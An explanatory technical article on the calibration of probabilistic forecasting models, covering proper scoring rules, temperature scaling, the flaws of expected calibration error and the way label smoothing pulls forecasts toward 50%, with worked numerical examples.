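# Label smoothing, confidence penalties and the calibration of forecasting models

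## Calibration and how a trained model comes to state a probability

If a forecaster answers "70%" to a hundred questions about elections and rainfall, and about seventy of the events happen, the forecaster is calibrated at 70%. Calibration in general means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every level, so about a tenth of the events given 10% happen, and about nine-tenths of those given 90%.

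Meteorologists worked out much of the early theory of calibration for weather forecasts, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to classifiers and to models that forecast real events. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, gives the example of a diagnostic model that assigns a patient a 70% chance of having a disease. A doctor can rely on that number when choosing a treatment only if about 70% of patients given that number have the disease. Neural networks have often given probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Several regularisers discourage such extreme values during training, and the best known are label smoothing, the confidence penalty and focal loss. Whether they produce probabilities that match how often events happen depends on how a model arrives at a probability.

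A model that gives an event probability f(X) is perfectly calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every p, where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, measure the calibration error at each p as p minus the actual frequency of events given that probability. If events given 90% happen 80% of the time, the error is +0.1 and the model is overconfident at 90%. If they happen 95% of the time, the error is −0.05 and the model is underconfident. Below 50%, the signs reverse, so a negative error means overconfidence. For example, a model that gives 10% to events that happen 20% of the time is overconfident because it gives a 90% chance that they won't happen.

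A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If 500 of 1,000 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 50% every time is calibrated. So is one who gives 90% to half of the questions and 10% to the rest, provided that 450 of the first group and 50 of the second resolve yes. The two forecasters differ in refinement, which is how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that do not, apart from calibration.

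The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the 0 or 1 outcome, depends on both qualities. Lower is better. The person who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and the person who sorts the questions scores 0.09. Someone who sorts them equally well but answers 99% and 1% scores 0.0981, which is the same refinement error of 0.09 plus a calibration error of 0.0081, the squared gap between 99% and 90%. The same split holds for a family of losses. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible adjustment of the finished probabilities would remove exactly the calibration error and leave the refinement error.

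### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a neural classifier outputs logits, one unbounded number for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

π_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

For a yes/no question a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a logit of 0 gives 50%, 0.85 gives 70%, 2.2 gives 90% and 4.6 gives 99%. Training has to connect these percentages to frequencies in the world, because neither formula does. Softmax will turn any list of numbers into positive values that sum to one.

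To train such a model, developers collect past cases with known outcomes and adjust the network's weights to lower the average log loss, usually called cross-entropy in machine learning. For a forecast probability p, the log loss is −log p if the event happened and −log(1 − p) if it did not. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit is p − y, where y is the outcome. Each training step therefore pushes the logit up for events that happened and down for events that did not, in proportion to the gap between p and y.

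### Strictly proper losses

The training data never contain a probability, only zeros and ones, so it is not obvious why a model should end up at 70% on anything. The answer lies in the average. Suppose an event has true probability q and the model gives it p. The expected log loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and its derivative is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). This is negative for p below q and positive for p above q, so the expected loss is lowest at p = q and nowhere else. For the Brier score the expected loss is

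q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is again lowest only at p = q. The leftover q(1 − q) is the unavoidable cost of an uncertain event.

A loss with this property is strictly proper. Plenty of reasonable-looking losses lack it. The absolute error |p − y| has the expected value q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p, so whenever q is above one half the best answer is 100%. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the expected losses are:

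| Stated probability | Log loss | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.420 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.340 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.304 |

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 so that forecasters could not gain by misreporting their beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the history of such scores through meteorology and economics. Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward to maximise, which changes only its sign.

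The result also holds for a model that forecasts many different cases. Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem that, under a strictly proper loss, the average loss over all cases is lowest if and only if the forecast for each input x is the true probability of the outcome given x. That forecast is the population minimiser, the prediction that minimises a loss given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. It is calibrated, and no forecast from the same inputs has better refinement. The converse of the theorem also holds, so a loss that is not strictly proper cannot guarantee this result for every distribution of cases.

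### How a proper loss can still leave a model overconfident

Real training uses a finite list of cases, each with one outcome. If ten questions each have a true probability of 70% of resolving yes, and seven do, a model that cannot tell them apart does best by giving 70% to all of them, for an average log loss of 0.61. A model with enough parameters to recognise each question can give 99% to the seven and 1% to the other three, which lowers its training loss to 0.01. On a new question of the same kind, an answer of 99% has an expected loss of 1.39.

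For an event that happened, the derivative p − y shrinks as p approaches 1 but isn't zero at any finite logit, so training keeps pushing the prediction toward certainty. Raising p from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on that example from 0.105 to 0.010, and raising it to 99.9% cuts the loss to 0.001. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, raising its confidence on them is the main way left to lower the loss.

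*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made it widely known that modern neural networks can be poorly calibrated. In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana had reported that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes/no tasks. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet classified more images correctly, but its average confidence (the probability it gave to its top answer) was far above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error, an average of the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet.

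Guo and colleagues found that calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider and improved when they used more weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In one run, the share of misclassified test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting on log loss, so its predicted probabilities got worse even as it classified more images correctly. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that size causes overconfidence. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated. Size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference, and they concluded that architecture matters a great deal.

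A model doesn't have to be oversized to be overconfident. Logistic regression has one weight per input feature, adds up the weighted features to get a logit, and applies a sigmoid. Bai and colleagues studied it under very favourable conditions, where the data come from a logistic model, the inputs are Gaussian, and the number of examples n is much larger than the number of weights d. They proved that when n and d grow together at a fixed small ratio d/n, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level between 50% and 100%. The gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency is roughly a positive constant times d/n.

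Estimation error causes the overconfidence. With finite data, the fitted weights point slightly away from the true ones, so part of the variation in the model's logit is unrelated to the outcome. When the model's logit is z, the true logit is on average only a fraction of z, with scatter around that value. The shrinkage and the scatter both pull the actual frequency toward 50%, but the model's probability is computed from z alone. In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, Bai and colleagues found the predicted overconfidence at every sample size, and more of it with fewer examples. They also found it on real photographs, where the Gaussian assumption does not hold.

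The proof covers only models without regularisation, and Bai and colleagues note that penalising large weights will generally reduce the error. They also built a replacement for the sigmoid that produces slight underconfidence, though in simulation only for probabilities between 50% and 51%. If the number of features, d, stays fixed while the number of examples, n, grows without limit, the model is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident. The bias towards overconfidence arises when d is a substantial fraction of n. This is a natural worry in forecasting, where each additional example is a question whose outcome someone had to wait for.

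A language model can express a probability in two ways. A developer can read off the softmax probability of the token "yes", or ask the model to write a figure such as "70%" in its answer. The two figures may differ. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) summarises earlier research as finding that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the phase in which they learn to predict the next token under cross-entropy. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before the answer both tend to worsen calibration. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) examines written confidence in models that take images as well as text. It reports that most are systematically overconfident, but that OpenAI's o3 is well calibrated.

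### Temperature scaling

The remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended leaves the trained network alone and corrects its output with one number. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a temperature T > 0 before the softmax:

π_k(T) = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities toward each other, and a temperature below 1 makes them more extreme. On a yes/no question, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A forecast of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. With T = 2, the odds become the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and the forecast becomes 75%. The same temperature changes 99% to 91% and 60% to 55%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

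Developers choose T by minimising log loss on labelled cases kept out of training. Minimising the same loss in training produced the overconfident model, but T is a single parameter and has very little room to overfit. Mattei and Loureiro give this as the classical explanation, but caution that in theoretical work on logistic regression, calibration does not simply get worse as the number of parameters grows, so overfitting may not be the only cause. They also show that the best T makes the average log loss on the held-out cases equal to the average that the model's own probabilities imply. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. Dividing by T preserves the order of the logits, so the model's top answers, and therefore its accuracy, did not change.

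Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, so it can only correct probabilities that are too spread out or too bunched together. If a model gives 50% to events that happen 30% of the time, no temperature will change that 50%. Fitting the temperature on a small held-out set is also risky. If the model's top answer happens to be right on every case in the set, the fitted temperature goes to zero and every forecast becomes a certainty. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard.

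### What a capped loss changes

Temperature scaling acts after training, while a confidence-capping regulariser changes the loss itself, which raises three questions that are easily confused. The first is which prediction minimises the altered loss over the whole population, known as the population minimiser. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the 0 and 1 in the training data with less extreme targets, and the derivations above show how to calculate the optimal prediction for an event with true probability q. This optimum does not depend on the amount of data or the size of the network.

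An ordinary network fitted on a limited sample may give 95% to events that happen 80% of the time. Training it with a loss whose population minimiser is underconfident could bring its forecasts closer to 80%, or could overshoot. Which of these happens has to be found by experiment because it can't be derived algebraically, and a good experimental result does not make the loss proper.

Gneiting and Raftery describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and the events that materialise, so nobody can compute it for questions that are still open, however the model was trained. Guo and colleagues assumed that their training, validation and test cases came from the same distribution. A forecaster who relies on calibration measured on last year's questions makes much the same assumption about next year's.

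## How calibration is measured

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 90% was right. To check calibration, an evaluator has to group forecasts and compare those in each group with their outcomes. The result depends partly on the choice of groups.

Three imaginary forecasters make the measures easier to compare. Half of their questions have a 90% chance of resolving yes, and the other half have a 10% chance. Forecasters A and B are the two calibrated forecasters from the earlier example. A gives the true probabilities, and B always answers 50%. Forecaster C separates the two groups of questions as well as A does but is slightly underconfident, answering 86% and 14%.

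### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against the probability that the forecaster gave them. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) cites 1977 work by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler as an early source. The usual method, which Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) describe in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and plots one point for each bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

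Suppose C answers 1,000 questions and the outcomes match the true probabilities exactly. With ten bins, 500 forecasts fall in the bin from 80% to 90%. These forecasts average 0.86, and 450 of the events happen, so the bin's point is (0.86, 0.90). The other 500 forecasts fall in the bin from 10% to 20% and give the point (0.14, 0.10). The line through the two points is steeper than the diagonal, which indicates underconfidence, whereas an overconfident forecaster's line is flatter than the diagonal.

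The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |o_m − f_m|

Here n_m is the number of forecasts in bin m, n is the total number, f_m is the average forecast in the bin and o_m is the observed frequency. For C, both gaps are 0.04 and each bin has a weight of one half, so the ECE is 0.04. A's ECE is 0. B has a single point at (0.5, 0.5), so its ECE is also 0.

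ECE uses absolute gaps, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Someone who answered 94% and 6% would be as overconfident as C is underconfident, and would have the same ECE and Brier score. Their expected log losses differ slightly, at 0.337 for the overconfident forecaster and 0.332 for C, compared with 0.325 for A. A regulariser that discourages extreme probabilities could turn an overconfident forecaster into an equally underconfident one without changing the ECE.

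### The top answer, every answer, and the event itself

Most ECE figures for image classifiers, including those from Guo and colleagues, are top-class figures, which cover only the answer the model rates most likely. On yes/no questions, this can hide a serious error. Suppose a forecaster gives "yes" a 90% probability on half of the questions and 10% on the rest. In the first half, 80% resolve yes, and in the second, none do. The answer the forecaster rates more likely is then right 80% of the time in the first half and 100% in the second. The average is 90%, which matches the forecaster's confidence in that answer, so the top-class ECE is 0. But every probability of "yes" is ten percentage points too high, so an ECE computed on those probabilities is 0.1.

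With more than two possible outcomes, there are two stricter conditions. Class-wise calibration requires each class to occur, for example, 30% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 30%. Full calibration applies to the whole set of probabilities, so among all three-way elections with a forecast of 50%, 30% and 20%, the three results must occur in those proportions. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove that full calibration implies class-wise calibration, which implies top-class calibration, and that the reverse implications do not hold in general. For a yes/no question, class-wise and full calibration are the same, because the probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes". Forecasting studies therefore need the ECE of the event's probability, not the top-class ECE.

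### Splitting the Brier score

A and B both have an ECE of 0 but differ in refinement, which the Brier score also measures. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 divides the refinement error into two terms, resolution and uncertainty:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is the same for all forecasters who answer the same questions.

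| Forecaster | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% and 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| B: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C: 86% and 14% | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0916 |

A and B have the same ECE, and C's is worse. C's Brier score, however, is almost as good as A's and far better than B's. B's Brier score is 0.16 worse than A's because B ignores available information. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) calculates this difference for the same pair of probabilities. Recalibration could make C identical to A, but it could not distinguish between questions to which B gives the same probability.

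Developers who tune a regulariser by ECE can therefore end up with something closer to B. In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) train classifiers with a penalty that pulls together the predictions for similar inputs. They warn that strong smoothing can lower ECE while worsening accuracy and log loss, so they choose the penalty's strength by log loss on validation data.

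The decomposition needs several forecasts at each probability. If a model never gives the same probability twice, each question forms its own group, and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, the reliability term then equals the whole Brier score, so the decomposition adds no information. Replacing each forecast with the average for its bin restores an exact decomposition, but it applies to the averaged forecasts, which differ slightly from the model's own.

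### Where ECE goes wrong

The choice of bins can greatly change both a reliability diagram and the ECE. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Reliability diagrams with nine, ten and eleven equal bins looked drastically different, and the one with ten had a sharp spike near 25%, which they attribute to a sparsely filled bin. In the example above, putting all of C's forecasts into one bin would make the average forecast and the observed frequency both 50%, giving an ECE of 0.

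Errors can also cancel inside a narrower bin. Suppose a model gives 82% to events that happen 92% of the time and 88% to equally many events that happen 78% of the time. The bin from 80% to 90% has an average forecast of 85% and an observed frequency of 85%, so it contributes nothing to the ECE, although every forecast in it is wrong by ten points. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) construct a more extreme case in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, where the error stays the same size but changes sign many times as the forecast rises from 0 to 1. When there are many more sign changes than bins, the binned error is close to zero.

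Narrow bins reduce cancellation but contain fewer questions, so chance creates larger gaps between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. If A answers 100 questions, 50 of each kind, the number of events that happen in each group will rarely match its expected value. A's measured ECE will average about 0.033, although its true value is 0. C's will average about 0.049, so the average measured difference between them is 0.016, when the true difference is 0.04. With 1,000 questions, A's average falls to about 0.011.

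The upward bias of ECE is worst for well-calibrated forecasters. Gruber and Buettner show, using an approximation and simulations, that the bias shrinks as the test set grows and that the estimate is most sensitive to test-set size when the true error is small. A comparison of two training methods can therefore change with the size of the test set, even if the models stay the same. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Chatterjee and Barber calculate that the average squared gap is about K/(6n) with K bins and n questions. Ten bins and 100 questions give 0.017, or a typical gap of 13 percentage points from chance alone. With 1,000 questions, the typical gap is still 4 points.

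No estimator can avoid the problem entirely without assumptions. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem for models whose forecasts can take any value in some interval around a probability c. For any estimator of the squared calibration error, there are data on which its expected value is wrong by about c(1 − c)/2 or more, however large the sample. For forecasts around 50%, that is 0.125. When every forecast is different, the observed frequency could jump sharply from one probability to the next, and a finite sample cannot rule this out. The difficulty disappears if we assume that the frequency changes fairly smoothly, or if the forecaster uses only a few round numbers.

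### How many resolved questions a check needs

The observed frequency of n independent events with true probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A gap g equals two standard errors when

n = 4p(1 − p) / g²

For C's forecasts of 86%, p is 0.9 and g is 0.04, so n is 4 × 0.09 / 0.0016, or 225 resolved questions. Checking the forecasts of 14% separately takes another 225. Even then, the evaluator would detect the gap only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to be smaller than 0.04 as larger. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 440 questions per group.

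Near 0, the same gap of 0.04 would take fewer questions, because p(1 − p) is smaller. But a gap of 0.04 is enormous there. An insurer who hears 1% when the truth is 5% will set premiums at a fifth of the right level. The useful question is usually whether a probability is wrong by some fraction of itself, and for a gap of half the true probability the formula becomes n = 16(1 − p)/p:

| True probability | Gap to detect | Resolved questions needed |
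|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 144 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 1,584 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 15,984 |

Regularisers that cap confidence have their most distinctive effects on forecasts near 0% and 100%, where a few hundred resolved questions provide very little evidence about calibration. If a model gives 0.1% to each of 100 events and none of them happens, the outcomes are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true probability of almost 3%. The same numbers apply near 100%, where the rare outcome is that the event doesn't happen.

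All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Fifty questions that depend on the same election contain much less information than fifty unrelated ones, so a sample of related questions has to be larger.

### Other ways to estimate calibration error

Several estimators fix one or more of ECE's faults. Debiased estimators correct for gaps that arise by chance. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed frequency, so an evaluator can estimate that variance from the outcomes and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that, with this correction, the number of samples needed grows with √B instead of B for a model with B distinct forecast values, none of them too rare. The correction does not reveal errors that cancel within a bin.

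Dimitriadis and colleagues derive the bins from the data. Their method assumes that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. It orders the questions by forecast, starts with each outcome as its own group, and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises. The groups that remain are the bins. For rain forecasts at Niamey from a leading European weather model, one bin covered forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52, and it rained on 12.5% of those days. They also draw bands around the diagonal that show how far a calibrated forecaster's points would stray by chance.

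Kernel estimators replace bins with a weighted average of the outcomes at nearby forecasts. Forecasts of 79.9% and 80.1% then count as neighbours, but the evaluator has to choose how wide the neighbourhood is. Chatterjee and Barber use neither bins nor a neighbourhood width. They sort the forecasts, multiply the two differences between outcome and forecast for each pair of neighbours, and average the products. Chance errors in independent outcomes average out to zero, while an error shared by both neighbours contributes its square. For C the average product is about 0.04², or 0.0016, which is the reliability term in the table. On Amazon reviews, their estimator closely tracked the calibration error of four sentiment classifiers, whereas ECE with ten bins worked well for only two of them.

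Distance from calibration measures how far the forecasts are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set, so small changes in the forecasts cannot cause large changes in the measure. Exact calibration error, by contrast, can change sharply. If a model gives 50.1% to events that always happen and 49.9% to equally many events that never do, its exact calibration error is 0.499, yet moving every forecast by 0.1 percentage points to 50% would make it perfectly calibrated. Its distance from calibration is 0.001.

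Calibration error can also be measured by recalibrating the forecasts, because the best possible adjustment improves a proper score by exactly the calibration error. For C, the Brier score improves by 0.0016, which is again the reliability term. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the absolute gaps that ECE uses. The method fits the adjustment on one part of the data and measures the gain on another, so a poor adjustment makes the estimate too low on average and never too high. It can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

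To test it, they needed data with a known calibration error, so they took the predictions of 176 yes/no classifiers, fitted a model of how often events happened at each forecast probability, and drew new outcomes from that model. Most estimators of the absolute error that were fitted and evaluated on the same points were too high in 69% to 98% of the draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions. The typical V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error. Estimators fitted on the evaluation points were better at ranking the classifiers by absolute error, so the least biased estimate is not always the best one for choosing between models.

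### Scoring language models that forecast

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that calibration can penalise useful forecasts. In its example, forecasters estimate each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming pope. Giving everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the others, and one of the front-runners wins. The observed frequency is then 20% among the front-runners and 0% among the others, so this forecaster's ECE is about 0.01 instead of 0. But its Brier score is better (0.0085 instead of 0.0099), and so is its log loss (0.032 instead of 0.056).

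Much of the penalty in this example comes from scoring only one conclave. If front-runners won half of all conclaves, the 10% forecasts would be calibrated in the long run. The forecaster who gives everyone 1% avoids this noise because exactly one of the 100 cardinals always wins. On a small set of related questions, ECE therefore favours the least informative forecaster.

When a test set mixes common and rare events, averaging Brier scores gives the rare ones little influence on the ranking of forecasters. A forecaster who always answers with the base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events with a base rate of 50% but only 0.0475 for those with a base rate of 5%. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly and gives the base rate for the others scores 0.125. One who gives the base rate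 for the rare events, but lowers the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.1 and ranks higher. The Brier score is still strictly proper, so neither could expect to gain by misreporting a probability. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting the two groups separately. Log loss gives rare events somewhat more weight, but the imbalance remains.

A ranking can also favour overconfidence when many outcomes depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who faces questions about American politics in 2025 before the 2024 election, with each party equally likely to win. Answering every question as if one party had already won gives a poor expected score, but half the time it scores better than honest probabilities. Among many competing models, the winner is likely to be one that made overconfident forecasts that happened to be right. Testing on several separate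 periods makes such a win less likely.

Paleka and colleagues also reject accuracy as a main measure, since A and C have the same accuracy but different probabilities. They note that wrongly recorded outcomes can distort the log score, and recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. If a system does better on all of them, they suggest measuring its advantage over other forecasters directly, for instance by its profit on prediction markets.

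## Label smoothing and the probabilities it teaches

Label smoothing replaces each recorded outcome in the training data with a mixture of that outcome and the uniform distribution over all possible answers. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to improve the accuracy of an image classifier called Inception. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, write the smoothed target for answer k as

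(1 − α) y_k + α/K

Here K is the number of possible answers, y_k is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and α is the smoothing weight, often 0.05 or 0.1. On a four-way question with α = 0.1, the correct answer has a target of 0.925 and each of the others has 0.025. On a yes/no question with the same α, a 1 becomes 0.95 and a 0 becomes 0.05. The documentation of Flux, a neural network library, describes this as squeezing the labels towards 0.5. Training then uses the ordinary log loss with the new targets.

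### The forecast that minimises the smoothed loss

Let p_k now stand for the true probability of answer k, and q_k for the model's forecast. Answer k is correct in a share p_k of cases, so its average target is (1 − α)p_k + α/K. The log loss is linear in the target, which makes the expected loss

L(q) = −Σ_k [(1 − α) p_k + α/K] log q_k

The bracketed numbers sum to one, so this is the expected log loss for a case in which they are the true probabilities. Because the log loss is strictly proper, the minimum lies at those numbers and nowhere else:

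q_k = (1 − α) p_k + α/K

The population minimiser of the label-smoothed loss equals the true distribution only when every answer is equally likely. Horowitz and Gal kept plain cross-entropy in their own method because label smoothing is not a proper scoring rule.

For a yes/no question the formula becomes q = (1 − α)p + α/2. The lowest possible forecast is α/2, the highest is 1 − α/2, and the error is α|p − 1/2|, always in the direction of 50%. With α = 0.1:

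| True probability | Forecast that minimises the loss | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.09% | +4.99 |
| 2% | 6.8% | +4.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 86% | −4 |
| 100% | 95% | −5 |

Forecaster C, who answered 86% and 14% when the true probabilities were 90% and 10%, gave exactly the forecasts that this loss teaches.

The size and even the direction of the error depend on the question's framing. Suppose a cardinal has a 10% chance of becoming pope. If the model chooses among 100 cardinals in a single question, smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers his probability to 9.1%, towards 1/100. If the model answers a separate yes/no question about him, smoothing raises his probability to 14%, towards 1/2.

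### Rare events

In the first row of the table, the forecast is about 51 times too high. The ratio of forecast to true probability is (1 − α) + α/(2p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. An event with a true probability of one in 100,000 gets a forecast of 5.0009%, almost the same as the 5.09% forecast for an event a hundred times more likely.

Acting on such a forecast can be an expensive mistake. If a dam failure would cost a town $100 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening this year, the town should spend up to $100,000 to prevent it. A forecast of 5.09% would justify spending up to $5.09 million.

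The Brier score, which gives rare events little weight, rises only from 0.0010 to 0.0035. The expected log loss rises from 0.008 to 0.055. Measured by ECE, the error is five percentage points, about the same as for an event that is certain to happen.

A smaller α lowers the floor, but it has to be very small to help much. Keeping the forecast for a 0.1% event within a tenth of its true value requires an α of about 0.0002, and at that value smoothing has almost no effect on the rest of the range. Temperature scaling distorts probabilities differently because it acts on the odds. A temperature of 1.21 also turns 90% into 86%, but it turns 0.1% into 0.33%.

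### Undoing the shift, and why a real network may not follow it

The population minimiser is a straight line in p, so anyone who knows α can invert it:

p = (q − α/2) / (1 − α)

Inverting the formula turns a forecast of 5.09% back into 0.1%, and 86% back into 90%. In this ideal case smoothing leaves refinement unchanged, because different true probabilities still lead to different forecasts. Near the floor, however, the inversion is sensitive to small errors. If the network outputs 5.2% instead of 5.09%, the corrected forecast is 0.22%, more than twice the true value. The softmax can also output 3%, for which the formula gives a negative probability.

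A bigger difficulty is that the derivation assumes unlimited data. In the earlier example, ten questions each had a 70% chance of resolving yes, and seven did. With α = 0.1, a model that can't distinguish the questions minimises its loss by answering 68% to all ten. A network that can distinguish them can instead reproduce the smoothed targets, giving 95% to the seven that resolved yes and 5% to the other three. If it then gives 95% to a new question of the same kind, it is overconfident, even though an underconfident forecast minimises the expected loss. The inversion would increase the overconfidence by turning 95% into 100%.

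Networks behave differently on training data and new data. Müller and colleagues found that, in a network trained with label smoothing, the internal representations of CIFAR-100 training images from one class formed a tight cluster, while those of validation images spread out over the full range of confidence.

The ideal shift can still be visible in practice. In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet with several values of α on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. If a network followed the ideal line, its average confidence in its top answer would be α × (accuracy − 1/200) below its accuracy, and its top-class ECE would equal that gap.

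| α | Measured ECE | ECE on the ideal line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.73% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 3.17% | 3.26% |
| 0.1 | 6.53% | 6.45% |
| 0.2 | 12.05% | 12.98% |
| 0.3 | 18.04% | 19.53% |

The close match at α = 0.05 may be a coincidence, since the network already had an ECE of 3.73% without smoothing and ECE does not record the direction of an error. From α = 0.1 upwards, the measured error grows almost as fast as the formula predicts. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 66% throughout, so it would not have revealed the change.

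### Smoothing as a penalty on extreme forecasts

Label smoothing can also be written as ordinary training plus a penalty. Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021), in *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation*, split the loss into two cross-entropies, one against the recorded outcome with weight 1 − α and one against the uniform distribution u with weight α. Dividing by 1 − α and dropping a constant gives

cross-entropy + (α / (1 − α)) × D(u‖q)

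The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(u‖q) measures how far the forecast q is from the uniform distribution u. It equals the average of log(1/(K q_k)) over the K answers. For a yes/no question where q is the probability of yes, it is −½ log(4q(1 − q)), which is 0 at 50%, 0.51 at 90%, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. It grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1, so a forecast of 0% or 100% has an infinite loss even when it is right.

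The smoothing penalty can give a better forecast of a training example a higher loss. For an event that happened, the smoothed loss with α = 0.1 falls to 0.199 as the forecast rises to 95%, then climbs to 0.240 at 99% and 0.346 at 99.9%. Lienen and Hüllermeier question whether a loss should penalise forecasts for being closer to the observed outcome than the smoothed target is, since some of them may also be closer to the truth.

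### When the records are sometimes wrong

There is one situation in which the smoothed number is the right answer. Suppose that whoever records the outcomes gets each one wrong with probability e, whether or not the event happened. The chance of a recorded "yes" is then

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

which is label smoothing with α = 2e. An error rate of 5% corresponds to α = 0.1. The same equivalence holds with more than two answers, though the conversion changes. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* describes noise as replacing the label, with some probability, by a draw from the uniform distribution.

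That draw sometimes picks the correct label, so *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) derives an error rate of α(K − 1)/K, which is α/2 for a yes/no question.

In this situation, smoothing gives the probability that the record shows "yes" rather than the probability that the event happens. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, an event with a true probability of 0.1% has a 5.09% chance of a recorded "yes", but fewer than 2% of those recorded "yes" outcomes are real. The 5.09% is the right probability for a trader whose contract pays out on the official resolution, but the town with the dam needs the true probability of 0.1%.

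Forecasting data contain such errors. Paleka and colleagues cite mistaken or disputed resolutions on the prediction market Polymarket, and an earlier project that had an error rate of 1% to 5% when it resolved questions with an AI search tool. If errors at that rate were symmetric, they would correspond to α between 0.02 and 0.1. But real errors may well be asymmetric. If a recorder misses 5% of dam failures but reports a false one only 0.1% of the time, the chance of a recorded failure is about 0.2%, and a floor of 5% is far too high.

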